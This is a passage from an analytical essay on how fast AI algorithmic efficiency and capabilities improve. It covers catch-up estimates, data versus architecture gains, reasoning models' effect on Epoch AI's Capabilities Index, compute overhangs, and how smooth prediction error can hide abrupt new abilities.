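The highest estimates are for catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a range of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, Scher picked out the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model. He then fitted a line through those models to estimate how fast the compute needed fell each year. The median rate across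 scores was 16× per year, and an average using weights he chose by judgement was about 60×. For the following year he expected 20×, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 200×.

Critics raised several objections in the comments on Scher's full LessWrong post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. One commenter took the wide range of rates for individual scores, from about 2× to about 30,000×, as a sign that the method was unreliable. The commenter also thought that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, had driven the result, since their developers had used enormous compute to make up for weaker methods. Scher removed both models and got 44× with the same median, and the commenter withdrew the claim about them.

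Other objections still hold. Developers of newer models are more likely to have trained them with these benchmarks in mind. Newer models also often reason at length before answering, so they use less compute in training but more to answer each question, and the analysis leaves out this extra compute. But when Scher asked the critic for a forecast, the critic predicted a fall of about 13-fold over the next year, not far from Scher's 20-fold.

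Catch-up progress tends to be faster than progress at the frontier. Once one company succeeds, others know that the capability is possible, and they can train smaller models on the stronger model's outputs (distillation). Ho notes in his Epoch AI post that distillation makes an existing capability cheaper but does not let a developer reach a higher one with the same compute. A rate of 60× a year would therefore be strong evidence about how soon many people could afford a capability, but much weaker evidence about whether the best model is about to improve suddenly.

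Running costs are another way to check how fast algorithms improve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 3.2× yearly reduction in these costs for open-weight models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

| Estimate | Performance held fixed | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Prediction of Wikipedia and Penn Treebank text | about 3× | 1.5–64× (updated interval) |
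| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined score on 38 benchmarks | about 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI, catch-up only | Average of ten benchmarks | 16× or 60× | 2–200× |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, running costs | GPQA Diamond score | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× |

The estimates differ partly because they hold different things fixed. Text prediction mostly reflects pretraining, while benchmark scores also benefit from later training and from data that developers chose with questions like those in the benchmarks in mind. The estimates also cover different years, and each depends on a few uncertain data points because outsiders seldom know how much compute a company used. Ho's guess, which includes gains from training after pretraining, is about 10× a year with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 50×, though he warned that it could easily change.

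### What the figures count

Steven Byrnes doubts that the agreement between some of these numbers means much. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he noted that three well-known sources had given rates of about 3× or 4× a year, and argued that they were measuring different things. He admitted to having no experience of training language models and wrote the post quickly, but it is a useful breakdown. He separates five kinds of progress:

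- Changes to the learning algorithm itself, such as network design. Apart from the arrival of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the correct settings for it, he puts these at less than 10× in total since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year.
- Methods that make long inputs practical. He thinks these are very important but can't put a number on them.
- Software tuned to particular chips. This can speed up a careless first version 20-fold, but it has a ceiling, because no chip can do more than 100 per cent of its rated work.
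- Better data, including text that experts write for pay and text that stronger models generate.
- Changes that add abilities and have no natural measure in compute, such as reasoning training, tools and the handling of images.

Chip-specific tuning is easy to count twice. Suppose a company uses 60 per cent of its chips' capacity, buys many more, and finds that the larger cluster runs at only 40 per cent. If its engineers get it back to 60, they might call that a 1.5× algorithmic gain. But an outsider who already assumes the new chips run at 60 per cent would count the same improvement twice by adding that gain. Byrnes suspects that something like this explains Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate that efficiency improves about 4× a year.

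Byrnes tested his account on nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat costs about $73, while Karpathy puts the cost of GPT-2 in 2019 at about $43,000, roughly 600 times as much. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, chip-specific tuning 2.5 and better data 8, which multiply to 600. He offers this split as a guess to show that his account is possible, and says he did not check it in detail.

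### One large step and many small ones

Much of Byrnes's case rests on experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to rebuild the 22,000-fold gain from its parts. Starting with a small modern Transformer, they removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most improvements gave a gain of less than 2×. Together, they made the Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as the older kind of network, less than the 21.7× that multiplying the individual gains would give.

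Even with generous allowances for things they had not tested, such as better data, the total at this small scale came to under 100×. To find the rest, they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM, the older kind of network, reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, can look back at all the earlier tokens at once.

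The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extending the two curves gives a gap of about 77× at 2017 levels of training compute. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the researchers take as a typical large run in 2023, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 352.

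The next largest gain came from correcting an influential 2020 rule, which allocated too much of a growing budget to larger models and too little to training text. Research in 2022 showed that model size and training text should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues value this correction at 3.7× at 2023 budgets, assuming that developers had followed the old rule. All the smaller improvements together were worth 2.6×. The three factors multiply to about 3,360×. On a logarithmic scale, the move from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72 per cent of this total, and the corrected rule brings the share from changes that depend on scale to 88 per cent.

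This leaves the total 6.5 times short of 22,000×, a gap the researchers put down to data, untested improvements or errors in their curves.

Their result means that the smooth yearly averages can show improvement even when nobody invents anything new, because some inventions give larger efficiency gains as developers use more compute, and compute grows every year. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the network for each token, improves by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs. Measured against ordinary Transformers, the same series has a constant 2× advantage and does not improve.

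It also weakens the earlier arithmetic for a developer that stops adding compute. Such a developer would keep finding small improvements but lose the part of the yearly gain that came from running an old invention at a larger scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as far as there is compute to use them, and capabilities eventually stop rising once compute does. The real effect is probably less severe, but 41 per cent looks too high for a long freeze if efficiency was tripling only because compute was growing.

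This result is evidence both for and against sudden jumps. The 77-fold gain came from a single design change and equals about four years of progress at 3× a year. Earlier estimates of the same change at 2017 scales range from 20× to 60×, which would still be about three years or more. But a large part of the Transformer's eventual advantage appeared only as compute budgets grew, which spread the gain over several years. If developers in 2017 had already had 2023 levels of compute available, they could have gotten the whole gain at once.

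The experiments have serious limits. The researchers ran LSTMs only up to about 10¹⁷ FLOP and extrapolated the curve by five orders of magnitude, which Ho calls heroic in his Epoch AI post. Few people have tried to scale up LSTMs, so careful tuning might narrow the gap. The study measures errors in text prediction, covers methods only up to 2023, and includes no reasoning training. Ho also points out that models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which a theory based on scale does not explain well.

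### Gains that appear only at scale

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reached a similar conclusion from a different set of methods. His team at the University of Chicago added known improvements to a reduced version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three that helped at every size gave a combined gain of about 3.5×. The team's paper, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), reports that the improvements they had classed as dependent on compute did nothing for the small model or made it slightly worse. Published estimates put the gain from the most important of these, the Transformer, at 10× to 50× in large models.

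How much an algorithm helps can depend on the size of the model. Multi-query attention, for example, reduces the memory a Transformer needs while it processes text. When researchers first tried it in 2019, they saw little benefit because their models were too small for memory to be a problem. The method became valuable as models grew and memory became a bottleneck.

So a company may already know of a technique without knowing how much it would improve a large model. More often, techniques disappoint at scale, and Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A developer may learn the size of a gain only when it trains a large model, and outsiders learn it later.

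Tom Davidson, who led the earlier study of improvements made after training, doubts that the effect is this strong. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and notes that algorithmic progress did not slow when only a few organisations could afford the largest runs. Josephson accepts part of this but replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips. That is far more than independent researchers have, and probably enough to spot many methods that depend on scale. If he is right, well-funded developers will often see a large gain coming in their medium-sized tests, which makes surprises less likely inside the company but not outside it.

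### Better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge proposed another explanation for the high estimates. He argued that better training data had contributed far more than recent changes to the algorithms themselves, few of which had mattered much. Ho found this plausible. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs, although they are almost six years apart, long enough for a million-fold gain in efficiency at 10× a year.

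In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, and J. Han measured how much better training data and better model recipes each contributed to progress in pretraining. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public model recipe and a public collection of training text, then trained small models on different combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because text-prediction errors can't be compared between models trained on different text. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data improved results as much as using 12.0× the compute, compared with only 3.7× for switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe.

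As in the Transformer experiments, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. Multiplying 12.0× by 3.7× gives about 44×, but using the newest data and recipe together gave 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. The data did not improve steadily either. The Pile, a well-known later collection, did much worse than the 2019 text, probably because much of it was code, patents and legal opinions, which help little with simple questions in English.

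These experiments cover the scales at which good data should matter most. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit from careful selection, while very large ones may do better with more text of lower average quality. Patel and Han also think that new model recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory limits. Their measure of efficiency does not capture this. Most of the collections are better selections from the same web pages, so filtering alone will eventually stop producing gains.

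Progress also varies by subject. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses results from about 7,000 saved versions of models released between 2022 and 2026 to estimate the best score a developer can expect from a given amount of pretraining compute. Curves fitted to the earlier models described the later ones closely on four of six benchmarks, but in mathematical reasoning the best score for a given amount of compute kept rising. A developer who relied on a single yearly rate could miss this difference and be unprepared for the next model's mathematical ability, even if well prepared for its general knowledge.

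### What release cadence can do

An average rate doesn't show how evenly the gains arrive. Efficiency that triples every year for four years rises 81-fold, and so does efficiency that grows by half in each of the first three years and then 24-fold in the fourth. Comparing only the first and last models would give an average of 3× a year in both cases.

Amodei describes similarly uneven gains. In a 2025 passage that Byrnes quotes, he wrote that every leading developer regularly finds improvements of about 1.2×, sometimes 2×, and once in a while 10×. Given the values of k and yearly progress in Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper, a 1.2× improvement is worth about three weeks of progress at the frontier, a 2× improvement about two and a half months, and a 10× improvement about eight months, or between six and ten depending on which Llama generation k comes from.

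At 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, eight months of progress is about 10 points, or the usual gain from roughly four releases for a company that releases a model every two months. As with any jump in training, the company can spread those points over several releases, but its internal model gains them all at once.

Releases may still affect how often such discoveries come. Developers learn from customers' questions and corrections where their models fail and what data to collect, and better data seems to be a large part of progress. How much user data contributes is unknown, and Patel and Han list the value of new high-quality data among the questions they want answered. Product revenue also pays for larger training runs, which reveal methods that work only at scale and make those methods more valuable. Published methods spread gains to everyone, as when the Transformer became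 the basis of the whole field because its inventors described it in a public paper.

All of these effects would tend to speed up progress, but there is little reason to think they would make it smoother. More frequent large training runs might smooth it a little, since a company that does one every few months has less time to accumulate untested ideas than one that does so every two years. But this benefit depends on how often the company trains models, not how often it releases them.

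Byrnes thinks the whole record shows that researchers soon get close to the best a given approach can do with the available data and hardware, and that very large gains come from changing the approach. He expects a future kind of AI that learns without depending on human training data and needs very little compute, so its developers could improve it much faster than anyone can improve a language model. If he is right, releasing language models gradually would give society little practice with this new kind of AI. He calls the historical analogy weak evidence, and his forecast is speculative.

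## New training methods: what reasoning models did to the trend

Byrnes's view that very large gains come from changing the approach has had one good test since GPT-4. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. They probably took little more compute to train than the model they were based on, yet they did far better at mathematics, science and programming. OpenAI had released four models or updates in the previous five months, so frequent releases did not prevent a new method from arriving.

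### How a reasoning model learns

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and a model can predict mathematical writing quite well without reliably getting the right answer. Reasoning training adds a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards right answers:

1. Developers collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with a known result or coding tasks with tests.
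2. The model writes several attempts at each problem. It picks each word partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. A program checks the final answers and gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that it becomes more likely to write text like the successful attempts and less likely to write text like the failures.
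5. The changed model tries new problems, and the cycle repeats.

In a simple version, a model makes several attempts with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, and an average reward of r̄. The algorithm then changes the parameters in proportion to

Σ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log p(attemptᵢ)

where p is the probability that the model writes that attempt, and ∇ log p is the direction of change that makes the attempt more likely. Suppose the model solves a problem in two of eight attempts. The average reward is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

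The method therefore needs problems that the model can already solve some of the time. If a model is too weak to solve any of them, there are no successes to reinforce, which may partly explain why the technique took off only after years of progress in pretraining. The reward depends only on the final answer, so nobody has to show the model how to reason. Habits such as checking a result or dropping a failed approach become more common because attempts that include them succeed more often.

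Reinforcement learning can take very little compute. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning went through 90 rounds of it, with 64 problems in each round and eight attempts at each problem, or about 46,000 attempts in total. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, published in May 2025, assumes about 10,000 tokens per attempt and estimates the total at 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.01 per cent of the compute used to pretrain the model. But Microsoft had a head start that the companies that discovered the method lacked, because it first trained the model on worked solutions written by OpenAI's o3-mini.

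A reasoning model also uses more compute each time it answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes 10 to 20 times as much text with "extended thinking" on as without it. Users pay for this extra text, so the method moves part of the cost of capability from training to use.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the combined gain from these changes. It fits a curve linking pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's earlier models, finds the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divides that by the compute of GPT-4o, assumed to be o1's base model. The result is about 9× on GPQA Diamond. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the results range from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of 10×, but o1 probably needed less than 20 per cent more training compute than GPT-4o. By the conversion used earlier for efficiency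 gains, a 10× improvement is equivalent to about eight months of progress at the frontier.

A comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggested that training and longer answers each contributed roughly 3×. This assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is simply Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

Reasoning models gained most in mathematics, where a program can check the answer. They gained little in creative writing or in guessing where a photograph was taken, and about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement.

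### How large the step was

Epoch AI publishes a table of the models that set a new record on its Capabilities Index when they came out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set a record of 130.0 in June 2024. Twelve weeks later, o1-preview scored 135.8 and the smaller, cheaper o1-mini scored 136.6. The full o1 followed on 17 December with 142.7. The record rose by 6.6 points in twelve weeks and by 12.7 in six months.

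We need an earlier pace to convert those points into years ahead of trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the pace before April 2024 at 8.3 points a year. At that rate, a gain of 6.6 points would take nearly ten months. The gain took less than three, so o1-mini arrived about seven months early. Other reasonable choices of pace give very different results.

| Earlier pace | Points a year | Ahead of trend in September 2024 | Ahead of trend in December 2024 |
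|---|---|---|---|
| Records from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 2 years | 3.7 years |
| Records by non-reasoning models, 2023–2025 | 6 | 11 months | 1.6 years |
| Epoch AI's fit, December 2021 to April 2024 | 8.3 | 7 months | 1 year |
| Epoch AI's fit after April 2024 | 15.5 | 2 months | 4 months |

The slowest pace makes the jump from reasoning models look largest, but it is misleading. It starts with GPT-4, which was itself a large step, about 7 points above GPT-3.5 a year earlier. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 then led the index for roughly a year, longer than any model since. Because this baseline starts just after one step and stops just before the next, it measures only the flat stretch between them. The fastest pace makes the jump look too small because it includes the reasoning models, which counts the step we are trying to measure as part of the normal trend.

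The pace of 8.3 points a year is the fairest of the four because it covers both a large step and the flat stretch after it. Measured against that pace, reasoning models were about half a year ahead of trend when they first appeared and about a year ahead by December. These estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for o1-mini runs from 133.0 to 138.0, which puts the model anywhere from six weeks to nine months ahead.

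In September 2024, nobody could have told from o1-mini's score alone whether reasoning models had broken the trend. Epoch AI's trend for non-reasoning models, fitted later, gives a 90 per cent range of about 127 to 138 for a new record that month, and o1-mini falls inside it. By mid-December the top of the range had risen only to about 139, and o1 was well above it. A company that promised to slow down whenever a model beat the trend by six months would have had to choose its baseline in advance, and with some baselines o1-mini would not have triggered a slowdown.

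Later non-reasoning models caught up with o1-mini. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 in February 2025, five and a half months after o1-mini came out, but no non-reasoning model in Epoch AI's table reached o1. The comparison probably makes the old method look better than it was, because developers had started training ordinary models on text from reasoning models. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* suggests that xAI did this with the non-reasoning version of Grok 3, which was unusually good at competition mathematics.

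The change in pace mattered more than the initial step. Since September 2024 the record has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. By June 2026 the line fitted to the reasoning models had reached 162, while the older line, extended at its earlier pace, would have reached about 143. Less than 5 points of that 19-point gap came from the initial step, and the rest built up over the following 21 months.

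The acceleration is hard to date. Epoch AI found that the most likely turning point was 8 April 2024, five months before the release of o1-preview, the first reasoning model that people outside OpenAI could use. The 90 per cent interval, March 2023 to August 2024, also ends before that release. The early date is probably a result of the method, which fits two straight lines that have to meet. Such a fit cannot show a sudden step, so the steeper line has to start early to reach the high scores at the end.

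Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dropped that requirement. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted scores left out of the fitting. On three measures, the best fit was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, with a one-off jump between them and a slope two to three times steeper after the jump. These measures were the Capabilities Index, a combined mathematics score, and the length of task that AI agents can complete, as measured by the research group METR. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so the data are consistent with a jump but don't rule out a smooth acceleration.

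Frequent releases could have distorted the result, because more models mean more chances to set a record, which can make progress look faster than it is. The researchers prepared the data in four ways, including one designed to remove this effect, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

On the fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML, progress did not speed up. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on such conditions. Epoch AI warns that the other three measures draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and that the speedup may be narrower than the headline figures suggest. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

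### Room to grow on clusters that already exist

Researchers usually test a new training method with little compute before committing a large cluster to it. If it works, the company can move chips to it from other work, and the compute used for it then grows much faster than the company's total supply.

Developers had a lot of room to scale up reinforcement learning in 2024. Most had been using about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 1. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from 101 to 110, or 9 per cent. A second tenfold increase raises the total to 200, and a third raises it to 1,100, by which point the company needs a much bigger cluster.

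OpenAI moved quickly through this range. It said o3, released in April 2025, used ten times the training compute of o1, which came out four months earlier. Epoch AI interprets this as compute for the reasoning stage. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that the field was at an unusual crossover point. He said every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning, and that "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains."

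A tenfold increase every four months is a thousandfold increase a year, while the compute for whole training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI therefore expected reasoning training to reach the size of the largest runs within about a year and then slow to the general rate. The reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with scores close to o1's, took roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP, while the largest runs used more than 10²⁶, about 170 times as much. Growing tenfold every four months, reasoning training would close that gap in nine months.

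The more compute developers already have, the larger the jump a new training method can cause. Curves that OpenAI and DeepSeek published for mathematics problems suggest that each tenfold increase in compute for reasoning training adds about the same amount to the score. The tenfold increase from o1 to o3 came with a rise of 4.4 points on the Capabilities Index, although other improvements must have contributed. Suppose a new method first works at 10²³ FLOP when the largest clusters can manage a run of 10²⁶. Developers could then increase its compute tenfold three times, adding perhaps 13 points. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year and researchers find the same method three years later, developers could increase its compute tenfold about five times, adding perhaps 22 points.

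This is a compute overhang that builds up without a halt in training. Developers were using all their chips, but on an older method, so nearly all of that compute could be moved to the new one. Releasing models does not use up this reserve and can enlarge it, as with other unused compute. Finding the method early keeps the jump small, which supports the part of OpenAI's case that favours building soon, while clusters are modest. However, developers cannot plan when they will discover a new method.

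GPT-5 shows that the new training methods could raise capability without a larger training run. It probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a little over five months before, yet it scored 150.0 on the index to GPT-4.5's 137.6. In a rough illustration from Epoch AI, a company that might once have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could use the new techniques to get the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training.

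This weakens the argument, which Alexander offered as a guess at OpenAI's reasoning, that compute is a slow and visible bottleneck. Anyone who judged progress by the size of training runs would have expected GPT-5 to be a step back. OpenAI's total spending on research compute kept rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, but that spending covers thousands of experiments that outsiders never see.

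Developers could not use the whole reserve at once because they needed large numbers of new problems with checkable answers and had to run many experiments, which take longer on bigger models. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose a smaller model for GPT-5 partly because competition left it no time to apply the new techniques to one as large as GPT-4.5. These delays spread the gains over more than a year. Release policy did not cause the delays, and they would shrink if developers learned to generate good problems automatically.

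Several analysts expected the fast pace to slow once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute. Epoch AI thought in September 2025 that the pace could not last much more than another year. A LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, found that the length of task AI agents could complete was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. By the crude conversion above, increasing reasoning compute tenfold every four months adds about 13 points a year to the Capabilities Index, while increasing it fourfold a year adds less than 3.

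The slowdown had not appeared by mid-2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June, half a point above the trend line. Either reinforcement learning could improve models further than these estimates implied, or the progress came from something else, such as better methods, better data or larger pretraining runs.

### What early release changed

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was "navigating the new paradigm of chain-of-thought models" and wanted to learn from how people used them. It claimed that the public should meet a new kind of model while the model is still fairly weak, but not that releasing models had prevented a sudden jump in capability. It released o1-preview three months before o1, consistent with this view.

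The largest step in the public record was 6.6 points, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini. We estimate that this step would have been larger without the early release. If OpenAI had waited for o1, the record would have risen 7.5 points at once from 135.2, the score of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which would have been the best public model at the time. The step would have been 9.4 points if OpenAI had waited for o3, and 12.4 if it had waited for GPT-5. These estimates assume that no rival released a reasoning model in the meantime.

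Releasing a preview three months early therefore shrank the largest step by less than a point. Releasing early and then continuing to release made it about half the size it would have been with a single launch in August 2025. Frequent releases clearly helped after the discovery. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023, so the company had the idea for perhaps a year before customers could try it.

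The size of the public step depends heavily on the assumption about rivals. If other companies were close to the same discovery, one of them would probably have released a reasoning model before August 2025 anyway, and the step would have been smaller than 12.4 points. But the release of o1-preview may have sped them up. Every competitor learned from it that the method worked, and they could train on worked solutions from later models, as Microsoft did with o3-mini. DeepSeek released R1 only four months after o1-preview. Although o1 held the index record for longer than any model except GPT-4, Epoch AI found that its lead lasted barely three months.

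Early release probably made the jumps in publicly available capability smaller. It probably also brought more companies into reasoning training sooner, and some of the 14 points a year came from competition among them, though nobody has measured how much.

### Whether the next method will be larger

Reasoning models are one case, and it matters for iterative deployment whether the next new method brings a similar gain in capability or a much larger one. Google DeepMind has based its safety plans on the expectation that the gain will not be much larger. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that "there will not be large discontinuous jumps in general AI capabilities" as long as inputs such as compute and research effort increase fairly gradually.

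Shah and colleagues need the assumption because if AI went in a single step from today's chatbots to a system that made all human economic work obsolete, developers would almost certainly have failed to foresee some major problem. They judge that progress does not appear to be that discontinuous. If they are right, developers can test their safety methods on each generation and catch mistaken assumptions as capabilities grow. Developers can also prepare for what might plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale and leave much stronger systems for later.

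Reasoning models weaken this assumption but don't refute it. Training o1 took less than 20 per cent more compute than training GPT-4o, but capability rose about as much as it would have from a 10× increase in compute. That is a discontinuity relative to inputs. But it put capability a year ahead of trend, which is far from making human work obsolete, and a developer preparing for the next several increases in scale would have been ready for it.

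DeepMind's assumption does not limit how fast AI progresses in calendar time. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems will automate research and speed up their own development, so inputs that now take years to grow might grow as much in months. A developer that tests its methods at every tenfold increase in reasoning compute would have had about four months for each round between o1 and o3. At a faster pace, it would have the same number of rounds but less time for each.

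The argument also supports gradual development more than gradual release. DeepMind needs a chance to test each generation of models before building the next, and a company can do much of that testing internally. Release adds valuable findings from outsiders, but whether progress is continuous does not depend on it.

In *State of play of AI progress*, published in Interconnects in 2025, Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, made a more technical case against a leap. He compared language models with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which became far stronger than any human through reinforcement learning, and saw no sign that they were on a similar path. AlphaGo's environment was just the game, with fixed rules and an unambiguous winner. Most valuable work takes place in a complicated environment, where there is seldom a simple way to check whether an action was good.

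Lambert also thinks that benchmark curves exaggerate progress. Developers treat popular tests as targets and pay up to millions of dollars for training data that closely resembles them, so models can fail a test one year and pass it the next without a comparable leap in general intelligence. He expects AI to become reliable, one area after another, at many tasks that it now does occasionally. He thinks current reinforcement learning helps models reason at length in fields covered in pretraining, and that using it to teach entirely new fields is an open research problem. That fits how the method works, because a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from.

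The evidence since then is mixed for him. He predicted a lot of progress without an obvious acceleration, but Epoch AI found a clear acceleration on three of four measures. Those three depend mostly on mathematics and programming, where developers focus their training and can check the results. The fourth, which developers had not targeted, showed no acceleration. His AlphaGo comparison looks weakest in mathematics, because a computer can check a formal proof as strictly as it can score a game of Go. The hundreds of results OpenAI published from its unreleased model in 2026 suggest that a steep rise in one checkable field is possible even if it does not carry over to other fields.

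Lambert's argument is about scaling up existing methods. He concedes that nobody knows what will follow reasoning models, and he does not think routine trial and error leads to ideas like training GPT-3 or scaling up reinforcement learning to make o1. One reader of his post pointed out that this leaves a gap, because a researcher might have an idea one morning that lets systems learn from a thousandth of the data the next day. If such an idea were worth 1,000 times the compute, it would equal three 10× improvements, or about two years of progress at the frontier, in addition to any gains from scaling it up on existing clusters.

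The low-compute AI that Byrnes expects would be an idea of this kind. His scenario is more worrying than the low compute alone would suggest, because the method could be scaled up so far. Reasoning training started about two factors of ten below the largest runs, and a method that worked on a few dozen chips might start five or six below them. The company that found it could scale it up by that whole amount before its next scheduled release, limited only by how quickly its researchers learned to use the chips. There is little direct evidence that such a method exists, and everything developers have scaled up so far has run into shortages of data, problems to train on, or time. If one is found, the inventor could still release weak versions first, as OpenAI did with o1-preview. But hundreds of other groups could also run a method that needs only a few dozen chips, and their release schedules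 would matter just as much.

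## Steady training gains and abrupt new abilities

A new ability can also appear without a new training method. Developers can improve pretraining steadily for years, and then their models can go from almost never completing some task to completing it fairly often. If that happens, the public would still see abrupt changes in what AI can do, even if a company released models in small, regular steps.

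### How developers measure prediction error

During pretraining, a model works through text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model "I really like" and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for every token in the test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

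L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e^L.

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.11, 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the model's score is their average, 0.60. A model that gave every token a probability of 55 per cent would get the same score. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 0.

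### How a smooth average can hide an abrupt change

Developers can predict fairly accurately how this error will fall as they add compute, data and parameters in the right proportions. They are much worse at predicting what the resulting model will be able to do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), an early paper on this contrast from Anthropic, collected cases where overall error fell smoothly but a particular ability appeared abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1 per cent of the time. The version with 13 billion got 8 per cent right, and the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where random guessing scores 25 per cent, DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters stayed under 30 per cent,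 while the full model, with 280 billion, reached 60 per cent.

Ganguli and colleagues compared predicting a model's ability at a single task to predicting the weather on a single day, which is harder than predicting the average for the season. Any one task makes up a tiny part of the text a model learns to predict, so the model can improve greatly at it while its average error barely changes. Suppose one token in every 10,000 is a digit in the answer to an addition problem. A model that guesses these digits at random gives the right one a probability of 10 per cent, for an error of 2.3. If it learns to add and gives the right digit a probability of 90 per cent, the error on those tokens falls to 0.1, but the average over all the text falls by only about 0.0002, which is too little to notice on a chart.

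Long tasks can produce the same effect even when a model's reliability on each step improves gradually. If a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes the task about 0.6 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰). At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds about 37 per cent of the time. A fivefold drop in the error rate per step therefore raises the success rate about sixtyfold.

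| Reliability per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 96% | 66% | 1.7% |
| 97% | 74% | 4.8% |
| 98% | 82% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Someone who tested only the short task would see gentle improvement and have little reason to expect what happens on the long one.

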